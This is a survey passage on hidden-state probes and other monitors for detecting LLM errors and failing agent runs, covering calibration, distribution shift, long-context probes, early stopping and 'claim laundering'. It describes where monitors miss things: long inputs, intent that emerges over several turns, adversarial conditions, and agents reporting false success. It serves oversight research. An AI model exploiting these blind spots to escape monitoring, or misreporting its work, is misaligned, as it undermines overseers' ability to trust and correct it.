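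The pattern also held on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions. Lu inserted each option as the model's answer and reused the directions from math and films. In all 16 combinations, W_meta was above 0.5 and W_truth was below 0.5. In the main math and film tests, the difference between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted the scores for response length and token probability.

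These results come from four models with at most 14 billion parameters and from a selected sample. Lu doesn't estimate how common conflict cases are in ordinary use. Each question contributes one right and one wrong answer, which removes most differences in difficulty between questions. An ordinary probe can use those differences, so it may rank errors well across questions even if it can't recognise a believed error. The test also covers only differences between averages. A nonlinear probe, or one trained on the target task, might find information about correctness that these directions miss.

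In the math sample, an escalation alarm that exactly followed the model's self-judgement would miss most of Qwen2.5-7B's errors and flag most of Llama's correct answers. Qwen marked 75% of its wrong answers as correct and only 7% of its right answers as wrong, while Llama marked 23% of its wrong answers as correct and 59% of its right answers as wrong.

Such an alarm could still catch errors that the agent suspects but doesn't mention. But a follow-up question could catch those too, and would require little more than one token of output.

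### Errors that resemble recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. The same process can produce both true and false answers. For example, the names "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" appear together many times in a model's training text. This association can help the model answer some questions about Obama, but it can also lead the model to answer that he was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu.

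They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences about facts from Wikidata, a public database. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from carrying information from the subject's name to later tokens, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", because the model had relied heavily on the subject. Otherwise they called it "unassociated". Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

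The next table shows how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues trained each probe separately for each kind of error, with equal numbers of errors and correct answers. They measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Detector (AUROC) | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
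|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The best probe was much worse at detecting associated errors than other errors, even when its training set included them. It still did better than answer probability, which was no better than guessing, so hidden states add some information about these errors. A probe on a different layer might do better, because this one used the last layer, which is often a poor choice.

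Associated errors were more common on popular subjects. For the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. A probe tested mainly on obscure facts will look better than it would on the subjects people ask about most.

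Some of the similarity comes from the sorting rule, which defines associated errors by their strong reliance on the subject. But when Cheang and colleagues corrupted the hidden states, which the sorting rule did not use, the effects on associated errors and correct answers were again similar.

They also fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors. The trained model refused 82% of new questions of this kind, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had answered correctly. Fine-tuning on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that led to them to only 33%.

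### Scores that hardly depend on the question

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a similar intervention to study the probe itself. They trained probes on 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. They then stopped later tokens from attending to the question's key words, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", and checked whether the probe changed its classification of the answer as right or wrong. They called the case "question-anchored" if the classification changed and "answer-anchored" if it didn't.

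For answer-anchored cases, the probe's estimates hardly changed when the researchers ran the model on the answer without the question, so the estimates can't depend much on whether the answer fits the question. They must reflect something about the answer itself, perhaps how familiar the name is to the model or how the answer is worded.

Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the probe's signal depends on the question when the model knows the subject, and on the answer when it doesn't. Part of the link between question anchoring and correctness could come from how they sorted the cases. If blocking the question usually makes the probe classify an answer as wrong, the classification can change only for answers it had classified as right, and those are more often correct. They also swapped the question's subject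 for another, using only cases where the original answer was correct. The probe's classification again changed far more often in question-anchored cases, which makes it less likely that the sorting explains the whole link.

Both papers find that where a probe's signal comes from depends on what the model has stored about the subject. Both also run interventions, but Cheang and colleagues look for changes in the model's output, while Luo and colleagues look for changes in the probe's prediction. Cheang and colleagues recommend external checks, such as comparing the answer with retrieved documents, whereas Luo and colleagues treat both kinds of signal as evidence of truth and build better detectors from them.

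The best of these detectors first estimates which kind of case it has, then strengthens or weakens the attention from the answer to the question before the probe reads the hidden state. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.887 to 0.940 on PopQA, which asks about subjects of varying popularity, and from 0.702 to 0.791 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. These figures cover all errors, so a detector could improve them without getting better at detecting associated errors. Testing the method separately on the errors that Cheang and colleagues identified would show whether it helps detect them.

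Self-judgement and recall may often coincide. A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago would probably endorse that answer if asked. But Cheang and colleagues didn't ask their models to judge the answers, and Lu didn't sort errors by how the model produced them, so neither study shows how far the two overlap. Recall can't easily explain Lu's results on mathematics, where most answers require several steps of calculation.

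### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

A probe can also fail because the agent's tasks differ from the probe's training data, as the trivia-trained probe did on GSM8K. Researchers have disagreed about how serious this problem is. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to differences in how probes were tested. Of the papers they surveyed, 54% tried only one kind of distribution shift. They trained over 2,000 probes and tested the main designs on data at five distances from the training data.

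Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which is close to what matters in escalation. They remove answers in order, starting with the one the detector rates as least reliable, and plot the average quality of those that remain. If AUC is the area under this curve, then

PRR = (AUC_detector − AUC_random) / (AUC_perfect − AUC_random)

A PRR of 1 matches a perfect ranking, 0 matches random removal, and a negative value is worse than random. For example, if the areas are 0.80 for the detector, 0.60 for random removal and 0.90 for a perfect ranking, the PRR is 0.67.

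The table gives the PRR for Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network, the probe that did best overall under shift. The probe uses hidden states from a middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The short outputs are answers to questions, and the long ones are mostly summaries.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Gemma 2 9B, short | Llama 3.1 8B, long | Gemma 2 9B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
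| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| No training: answer probability | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

The last row gives results for the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer. On short answers, the probe beat answer probability only for Llama, and only when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. Stacey and colleagues also tested ten other detectors, some of which combine hidden states with answer probability. On short answers, only one of them beat answer probability under any shift, scoring 0.59 against 0.57 for Llama under the mildest shift. On long answers, answer probability was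 useless, and so was the probe in most cases once the dataset changed.

These results depend partly on the quality measure, which was an automatic score of factual consistency. When a language model judged the answers instead, the performance of Llama's probe declined less on short ones. Its PRR was 0.68 on the same dataset and between 0.31 and 0.55 under shift. On long answers, it still fell from 0.33 to 0.14 or less.

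Some design choices that hardly matter on familiar data have a large effect on new tasks, so a developer who tests a probe only on data like its training set will miss that effect. In a smaller comparison averaged over both models, using the last layer instead of a middle one lowered the PRR from 0.58 to 0.52 on the same dataset, but from 0.25 to −0.05 on a different task. Using only the answer's last token instead of the average over its tokens had almost no effect on the same dataset, but lowered the PRR from 0.25 to 0.09 on a different task. Linear probes could also be much less robust than the small network, depending on their training.

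As with GSM8K, a probe trained on the new task can still find information about correctness. A developer can therefore fix the probe by retraining it on labelled cases from that task, but first has to notice that the task has changed.

Stacey and colleagues also tried an automatic remedy that relies more on answer probability the further a case's hidden state lies from the training data. For Llama's short answers, its PRR was 0.66 on the same dataset and 0.61 under the mildest shift. Under the three larger shifts it was 0.57, the same as answer probability alone, because the method no longer used the probe. Answer probability was not useful on long answers, and there the method scored 0.20 even on the same dataset, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone.

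These results all come from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and probes trained on 1,800 examples. Training on two or four times as many examples gave similar results in the cases the researchers checked.

### Code in another language

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested probes on programs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B. They tried to predict whether a program passes its tests and whether the model's own verdict on the program is right. A probe that reliably predicted wrong verdicts would find the faulty programs that the model judges to be correct.

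Such a probe would be useful because these models judge their own code poorly. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries, Qwen accepted 71.7% of its programs as correct, but only 40.2% passed. These figures and its balanced accuracy of 58.3% imply that it accepted about 65% of the programs that failed.

The next table compares a linear probe with the model's output confidence when the programming language changes between Python, C++ and Java. All values are AUROCs.

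| Model and target | Probe, same language | Probe, new language | Output confidence, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, program correct | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.755 |
| Qwen, verdict correct | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.643 |
| GPT-OSS, program correct | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.691 |
| GPT-OSS, verdict correct | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.536 |

The probe's score fell by between 0.09 and 0.17 in every row, but it still predicted GPT-OSS's verdicts much better than output confidence did. The researchers made GPT-OSS judge programs without its usual reasoning, which lowered its accuracy, so the result may not apply to normal use.

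Performance fell further when the benchmark changed. Campos and colleagues trained probes on LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, and tested them on BigCodeBench. The probes predicted whether the verdict was right no better than guessing would, scoring 0.480 for Qwen and 0.478 for GPT-OSS. Even probes trained on BigCodeBench scored only 0.639 for Qwen and 0.507 for GPT-OSS. Predictions of program correctness transferred better. Qwen's probe scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench after training on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.688 after training on BigCodeBench itself.

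Much of a probe's success on new tasks comes from recognising problems that the model tends to fail. When the researchers compared only programs for the same problem in a new language, every method's AUROC for program correctness was between 0.58 and 0.64. These methods can help decide which problems need testing, but they can't reliably pick out the one faulty program among several attempts.

The researchers improved transfer for Qwen by restricting the probe to a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls the model's verdict. They found this part by training the choice of dimensions so that copying them from one case into another changed the second case's verdict to match the first. The restricted probe predicted whether Qwen's verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.728 in a new language, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe. Probes using random parts of the same size scored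 between 0.48 and 0.61, so the improvement doesn't come just from using fewer dimensions.

This remedy did not generalise. For GPT-OSS, the restricted probe scored 0.646, slightly below the ordinary one. It also didn't predict program correctness significantly better than the best other method for either model. A part of the hidden state that controls the verdict doesn't necessarily show whether the verdict is right.

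### Long inputs and adversarial conditions

An agent's context can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens, but developers usually train probes on much shorter texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how this difference affected probes at Google DeepMind. Those probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not errors, so the results apply to correctness probes only by analogy.

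The researchers trained most of these probes on short inputs and multi-turn conversations. They then tested the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or between large collections of code. In the table, "missed" is the share of harmful inputs that a probe didn't flag.

| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, long | Missed, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
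| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Attention, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
| Attention, highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |

Averaging scores across an input dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens. If 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 5 and the other 899,900 tokens each score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless input. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but this one still failed to pick out the signal from so many other tokens. Using only the highest scores avoids dilution, but a long harmless text then has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

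The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. It worked on long inputs without being trained on any. Training an attention probe on long inputs gave similar results, but cost about 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither approach reliably caught harmful intent that emerges gradually over several turns of conversation. The selected probe missed about a quarter of these conversations, although its training set included similar ones.

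A correctness probe might face the same two difficulties. A window could detect one wrong tool call in a long run because the signal would be local. A plan that gradually departs from the user's request would resemble the harder case.

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) test probes for incorrect tool calls on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The probes were trained only on benign runs. Their AUROCs were between 0.62 and 0.70 on new benign runs and between 0.43 and 0.73 under adversarial conditions. The entropy of the tool call's token probabilities scored higher than the probe in all 12 combinations of model and condition. However, only six of 72 comparisons between the probe and output-side signals were statistically significant in the main test. All six came from Qwen2.5-14B in one adversarial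 condition, where the probe's AUROC was 0.431 and token entropy's was 0.758.

### Which errors will a probe miss?

A probe is most likely to miss an error that the model would defend if asked. The risk is greatest when the answer comes from a strong but misleading association with a well-known subject. Training on more such errors may not help much, since Cheang and colleagues included them when training their probes, which still reached only 0.69.

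A developer can't predict which errors the probe will miss on an unfamiliar task. The relation between hidden states and correctness may have changed, and the developer can't tell from a high score alone whether it still predicts correctness. Long answers are a particular risk, because the probability the model assigns to its answer may not be a useful fallback.

A developer can measure the problem by asking the model, after each case in a labelled log, whether its work is right, and then calculating the probe's recall separately for errors where the model answers "no" and errors where it answers "yes". Suppose the log contains 200 errors, and the model answers "no" for 120 and "yes" for 80. If the probe flags 96 of the first group and 12 of the second, its recall is 54% overall, but 80% on the first group and 15% on the second. With a false alarm rate of 10%, it would flag errors in the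 second group only slightly more often than correct work.

To catch the other 68 endorsed errors, the system needs evidence from outside the model, such as a unit test, a database record or a retrieved document. A second language model is a weaker check because it may make the same mistake.

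## Can a probe tell that a running agent is failing?

Most of the probes described so far score a single question or answer. An agent run has many steps, and the agent chooses each step after reading the results of earlier ones, such as a file's contents or an error message. If the agent misreads a file at step 3, it may write a wrong fix at step 10 and a false report at step 30. Often the only label is the final outcome, such as whether the finished code passes its tests. A probe trained on that label learns to treat every step of a failed run as a sign of failure, including the correct ones.

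Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 120 papers for *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and found almost no work on agents from before 2024, then rapid growth through 2025 and 2026. They point out that reliable estimates for each step don't guarantee a reliable estimate for the run. Suppose a run has ten steps, each step is right 90% of the time, and the run succeeds only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, 35% of runs succeed. If the errors all fall in the same runs, 90% succeed. If every run contains exactly one error, none succeed. A monitor that gives each step a 90% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated in all three cases.

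Lin and colleagues also tested stated confidence on four models in runs of up to 50 steps, and it didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all points in the runs hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

Some causes of failure lie outside the model. A probe can't predict that a website will go down, because the hidden states contain no trace of the problem until the agent sees an error message.

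One way to avoid relying on the single label is to check the work during the run. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) ran the test suite after every edit in 22,714 runs by two open models. Linear probes predicted with an AUROC of up to 0.83 whether the current code passed its tests. They also predicted the state of the code up to about 25 steps later better than chance. But these tasks start with code that fails its tests, so the probes may partly detect how far the run has progressed. They may also detect which tasks are hard.

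### Stopping a run in its first six rounds

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to stop failing runs early and save compute. They tested three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent must make an item by following multi-stage recipes, and in WebShop, it must find and buy a product that matches a request. Each model attempted each of 100 TextCraft tasks eight times and each of 200 WebShop tasks four times, for 800 runs in each environment. A round is one action by the agent and the environment's response. Runs could last up to 20 rounds in TextCraft and 10 in WebShop.

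Each of the first six rounds has its own probe, a logistic regression that reads the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action and predicts whether the run will end in failure. For Qwen2.5-7B in TextCraft, the AUROC was already 0.86 in the first round. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, it rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. For Llama in WebShop, the probes were close to chance for two rounds.

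The system stops a run if the probe's failure score is above the threshold in any of the six rounds, so a successful run has to pass every check. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, together they pass 98% when they stop the same runs and 96% when they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues limit the share of successful runs lost over the whole sequence. They use "recall" for the share of successful runs that survive, not the share of failures caught, so their 90% target means a false alarm rate of 10% per run. At that rate, an agent that succeeds half the time would lose five successes in every 100 runs.

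To set the threshold for one round, they count how many successful runs would pass it in a calibration set. They then compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, a cautious lower estimate of the true pass rate:

lower bound = Beta⁻¹(0.05; k, n − k + 1)

where n is the number of successful runs, k is the number that pass, and Beta⁻¹ gives the 5th percentile of a beta distribution. If 95 of 100 successful runs pass, the observed rate is 95% but the bound is only about 89.8%. A developer who requires a pass rate of 90% in that round would have to loosen the threshold until 96 runs pass.

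The required pass rate can differ between rounds. The researchers tried six values for each round, from 85% to 100%, which gives 46,656 combinations. They simulated each combination on a second set of tasks and chose the one that saved the most tokens while keeping a share of successful runs at least two percentage points above the target. They then tested that combination on a third set.

The table shows the share of generated tokens saved. "One check" is the best policy that can stop a run in only one round.

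| Environment and model | One check, 90% of successes kept | Six checks, 90% kept | Six checks, 95% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

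Checking a run several times helps most when the signal appears late, because the system can wait for it and still stop some runs earlier. The savings are averages over 20 random splits of the tasks and vary a good deal between splits. The share of successful runs kept was close to the target on average. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B in TextCraft, however, it fell below the target in up to four of the 20 splits, and in up to 12 without the two-point margin.

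The probe also did better than a classifier based on the agent's visible behaviour. With a 95% target, the probe saved 41.6% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, compared with 9.9% for the behaviour classifier. Combining the two added nothing. However, the behaviour classifier used only token probabilities, text lengths and a count of error messages, which, unlike the hidden states, contain almost no information about the content of the task.

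### How many runs a guarantee needs

The search over 46,656 combinations can pick one that was merely lucky on the second set of tasks. To guarantee a limit on lost successes, a developer has to fix the thresholds and test them on new runs. If the true share of successful runs kept is ρ, the chance that n successful runs all survive is ρⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the share is at least ρ, the developer therefore needs

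n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln ρ

successful runs, even if the system stops none of them.

| Guaranteed share of successes kept | Successful runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |

If the system stops any successful runs during this test, the developer needs more successful runs. The total number of runs also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Ruan and colleagues tried their method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, where Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 runs. At that rate, collecting 299 successes would take about 1,350 runs.

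The thresholds are also more cautious when few runs succeed, and when there is too little data to set a safe threshold, the system stops hardly any runs. For Qwen3-1.7B in ALFWorld, the system saved only 2% to 4% of tokens, although the probe's AUROC was 0.764. For Qwen2.5-7B, which succeeded in 250 of 477 runs, it saved 10.7% at the 95% target.

The guarantee covers lost successes only on tasks like those in the test. It doesn't cover how many failing runs the system will catch. The researchers measured savings in generated tokens, not in time or money.

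### The two Django tasks

As with single answers, a probe can achieve a high AUROC in these experiments by detecting failing runs or only by detecting hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times and solved one nine times and the other once.

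A predictor that uses no information from the run could give every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs, each with one failure and one success.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | Correct order |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | Wrong order |
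| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. This is the pooled AUROC, which compares runs across all tasks. Within-task AUROC compares failed runs only with successful runs of the same task by the same model. Here it is 0.5, because all those pairs are ties. A developer can use the predictor to decide which task to give to someone else, but not to identify which of the ten attempts at it went wrong.

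The two figures are related by

A<sub>pooled</sub> = w·A<sub>within</sub> + (1 − w)·A<sub>cross</sub>

where A<sub>cross</sub> is the AUROC for pairs from different tasks or models, and w is the share of pairs from the same task and model. In the Django example, w is 18%. With hundreds of tasks it becomes tiny. For one dataset of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, w was about 0.07%. Going from guessing to perfect discrimination within tasks would raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003. A researcher who reports only the pooled figure can't see whether the monitor recognises failing runs.

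Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both figures on 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. They compared a predictor based on visible features of the run, such as message lengths, error words and repetition, with one that used only the same model's failure rate on the same task.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Visible features, after 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
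| Visible features, after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Visible features, after 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Visible features, after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate of the task, run not seen | 0.945 | 0.500 |

A developer choosing by the pooled figure would pick the predictor that uses no information from the run. The visible features do contain some information about the run, and the amount increases as the run goes on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the increase isn't just due to short runs dropping out.

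### Hidden states, with the task held fixed

A monitor that reads only visible behaviour might miss a problem that is detectable in the hidden states. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used part of Silva and colleagues' data, in which Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. They fed the recorded text back through each model and read the hidden state at the last token of turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. They then used a linear probe on these states to predict whether the run would eventually succeed.

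Across turns and layers, the within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. No combination of turn and layer was statistically distinguishable from chance for Laguna, and only one was for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.551. The same hidden states identified the code repository almost perfectly, so they contained plenty of information about the task.

A baseline that used only the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns beat the best Laguna probe on pooled AUROC at all four turns, by between 0.029 and 0.093. Its within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, so text length helped to distinguish tasks but barely helped to predict which attempts at the same task would fail.

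These results rule out a strong early signal for this kind of probe, but not a weak one. The Laguna test used 142 tasks with both successes and failures, enough to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but it could have missed a true value of 0.53. A nonlinear probe, or one that combines many tokens, might also find more signal.

Monitors based on the text of the run did no better early on. Among existing systems, Automata had a within-task AUROC of 0.507 after the first turn, and EarlyEval had 0.49 to 0.52 after the first step on runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues put the range for early monitors at 0.50 to 0.55.

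Failures were also harder to predict for stronger models. Across 17 models, the correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The predictor used visible behaviour, so hidden-state probes may not follow the same pattern. If they do, results from small models will overstate how well a probe would work on a current frontier agent.

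### Do these results contradict the early-stopping probes?

Ruan and colleagues report no within-task figure. They kept all attempts at a task in the same part of the data, which prevents a probe from memorising that task. But the probe can still learn general signs of difficulty, such as a recipe with many stages, and recognise them in new tasks. The high AUROC in the first round may come largely from these signs.

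In WebShop, the sharp rise for Qwen3-1.7B between the first and third rounds is harder to explain by difficulty alone, since the task doesn't change. The probe may have detected that the agent had started badly. But by the third round the agent has also seen search results, which may make a hard request easier to recognise, and the runs still going are a somewhat different group. The researchers have several attempts at every task, so they could settle the question by computing the within-task AUROC for each round.

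Stopping attempts at tasks that the model almost always fails saves tokens even if the probe detects only how hard the task is and nothing about the attempt itself. But in that case, a P(IK) probe could stop the same runs before the first action. The system would also tend to stop the rare successful runs on hard tasks, because they would get the same high failure scores as failed runs on those tasks.

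Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested different, larger agents on real software, so their result doesn't show that the early-stopping probes failed to recognise bad runs. Ten turns is about a fifth to a quarter of a typical run in their data, whereas six rounds is more than half of the longest possible WebShop run. A signal that appears midway through a run would therefore show up within six rounds of WebShop but not within ten turns of their runs.

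Other results for whole runs have the same ambiguity. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) averaged the hidden states at each action over an entire run. A probe on this average predicted success on shell, database and Python tasks with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 for three coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It beat a method based on token probabilities over the whole run in eight of nine comparisons. But there was only one run per task, so we can't tell from these data how much of the signal concerned the run rather than the task. The probe needs the finished run, so it could check a result before anyone uses it but could not stop the agent midway.

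*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) found no signal of correctness in individual runs. Llama 3.1 70B answered 100 questions ten times each by searching for documents, and linear probes predicted whether a run would be correct with an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.56. This is a weak test of whether probes can recognise a failing run, because the model always answered 64 of the questions correctly and always got 23 wrong, leaving only 13 on which good and bad attempts at the same question could be compared. The result also suggests that probes don't always detect which questions are difficult, at least with so few questions to learn from.

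They also compared hidden states between attempts at the same question. When the states were more similar at the fourth step, the runs varied less in length (correlation −0.35), but this correlation disappeared after the researchers accounted for overlap in the retrieved text. The similarity was also about the same for questions the model usually got right (0.903) and questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.932), so an agent that reaches the same internal state each time may have settled on a wrong approach.

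### When stopping a run pays

A monitor that recognises some bad runs can still waste compute, because it also stops good ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate an agent trying to solve as many different tasks as possible within a fixed token budget. They compared using a failure predictor to choose which task to attempt next with using it to stop an attempt after five turns.

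With Qwen3.6-35B and a budget of two million tokens, an agent that took the tasks in order solved 53 on average, while one that chose tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved 162. The estimates of success came from the other model's results on the same tasks, and the simulation assumed that each task's average token use was known. A company facing new tasks would have to estimate both and would probably gain less.

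Stopping runs didn't help in a test on 250 tasks with Laguna. Adding a text-based monitor to the policy for choosing tasks lowered the average number solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, although none of these differences was statistically clear. Using the monitor alone led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than using the policy alone.

They then replaced the real monitor with simulated ones of known accuracy. Stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 when the budget was ten million tokens, and about 0.93 when it was five million. For runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor didn't help at any budget from two to ten million tokens, probably because an agent with a small budget uses it on tasks it nearly always solves, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

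These thresholds apply to saving tokens when the agent already chooses its tasks well and stopping a run gains nothing but its unused tokens, not to escalation in general. Ruan and colleagues measured savings against an agent that finishes every run, which is a much easier comparison. If an alarm sends the case to a human or a stronger model, the case may still be solved, so a false alarm does less harm. Catching a run before it does serious damage may also justify many false alarms.

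### Did the last step work?

A monitor can also look for a specific kind of error instead of predicting whether the whole run will fail. Some failures begin when an action has no effect and the agent carries on as if it had worked. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi et al., 2026) studied this in decision models, which are language models that choose between fixed options such as "stop" and "continue" in a single pass. A decision model reads the goal, the agent's record of what it has done, and the current state of the environment.

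In one example, the agent's goal is to turn on Wi-Fi. According to the record, the agent tapped the switch and completed the task, but the screen shows that Wi-Fi is still off. The decision model assigns a 65% probability to stopping, but a probe on the same model's hidden state estimates a close to zero chance that the step worked.

The researchers built such cases from 1,235 decision points in phone tasks, ALFWorld and WebShop. They made two versions of each point, with the same goal and the same claim of success, but the step had worked in only one of them, so the task's difficulty can't explain the results. When the claim was false, the four models they tested in all three environments still stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53% to 100% of cases.

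The next table shows how well two signals separated actual successes from failures among steps recorded as successful. The ranges cover three open models.

| Environment | Model's own output, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 |
| ALFWorld | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores are weak evidence for probing hidden states, because a simple classifier that read the text also scored 1.00 in both ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, a failed action produces the message "Nothing happens". The phone results are better evidence. On the full set of cases, the text classifier scored only 0.59, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the probes. A stronger model reading the text might close that gap. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the decision models on similar phone cases, its own output scored 0.84, higher than the original model's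 probe.

To find out why the output doesn't reflect the screen, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues copied hidden states at single layers from one version of a case into another and measured how much the decision changed. In a 32-layer model, copying layer 24 reproduced 60% of the screen's effect on the phone decisions but only 25% of the false claim's effect. Copying layer 30 reproduced 62% of the claim's effect. A probe in a middle layer can therefore read the evidence from the screen before the claim has its full effect on the decision.

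The researchers then used the probe in running agents. The system blocked the decision model's choice to stop, move on or buy if the probe indicated that the last step had failed. The researchers made 30% of actions fail silently in ALFWorld and WebShop, and 40% of first attempts at the decisive tap in a phone simulator. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Condition | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
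|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 77.2% | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Ask the model whether the step worked | 83.2% | 61.2% | 7.0% |
| Random blocking at about the same rate | 77.6% | 58.2% | 4.5% |
| Probe | 82.4% | 61.2% | 13.5% |

The probe raised the success rate in all three environments, but in two of them asking the model a direct question worked just as well. In ALFWorld, most of the gain came from repeating actions, regardless of how they were chosen, because about 80% of the checked steps had failed. The difference between the probe and random blocking there was not statistically clear. The probe clearly improved on the simpler methods only in WebShop.

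The probe also needed training data from the agent it was monitoring. A probe trained on the constructed WebShop cases had an AUROC of 1.00 on them, but in live runs it blocked 95% of purchases, and the success rate fell to 2.5%. Retraining it on 480 states from the agent's own runs fixed the problem. The probes read the hidden states of the decision model, not those of the model that wrote the record. Bhandari and Lingthep's probes did poorly on incorrect tool calls, so a probe that detects failed steps may not detect other errors in tool use.

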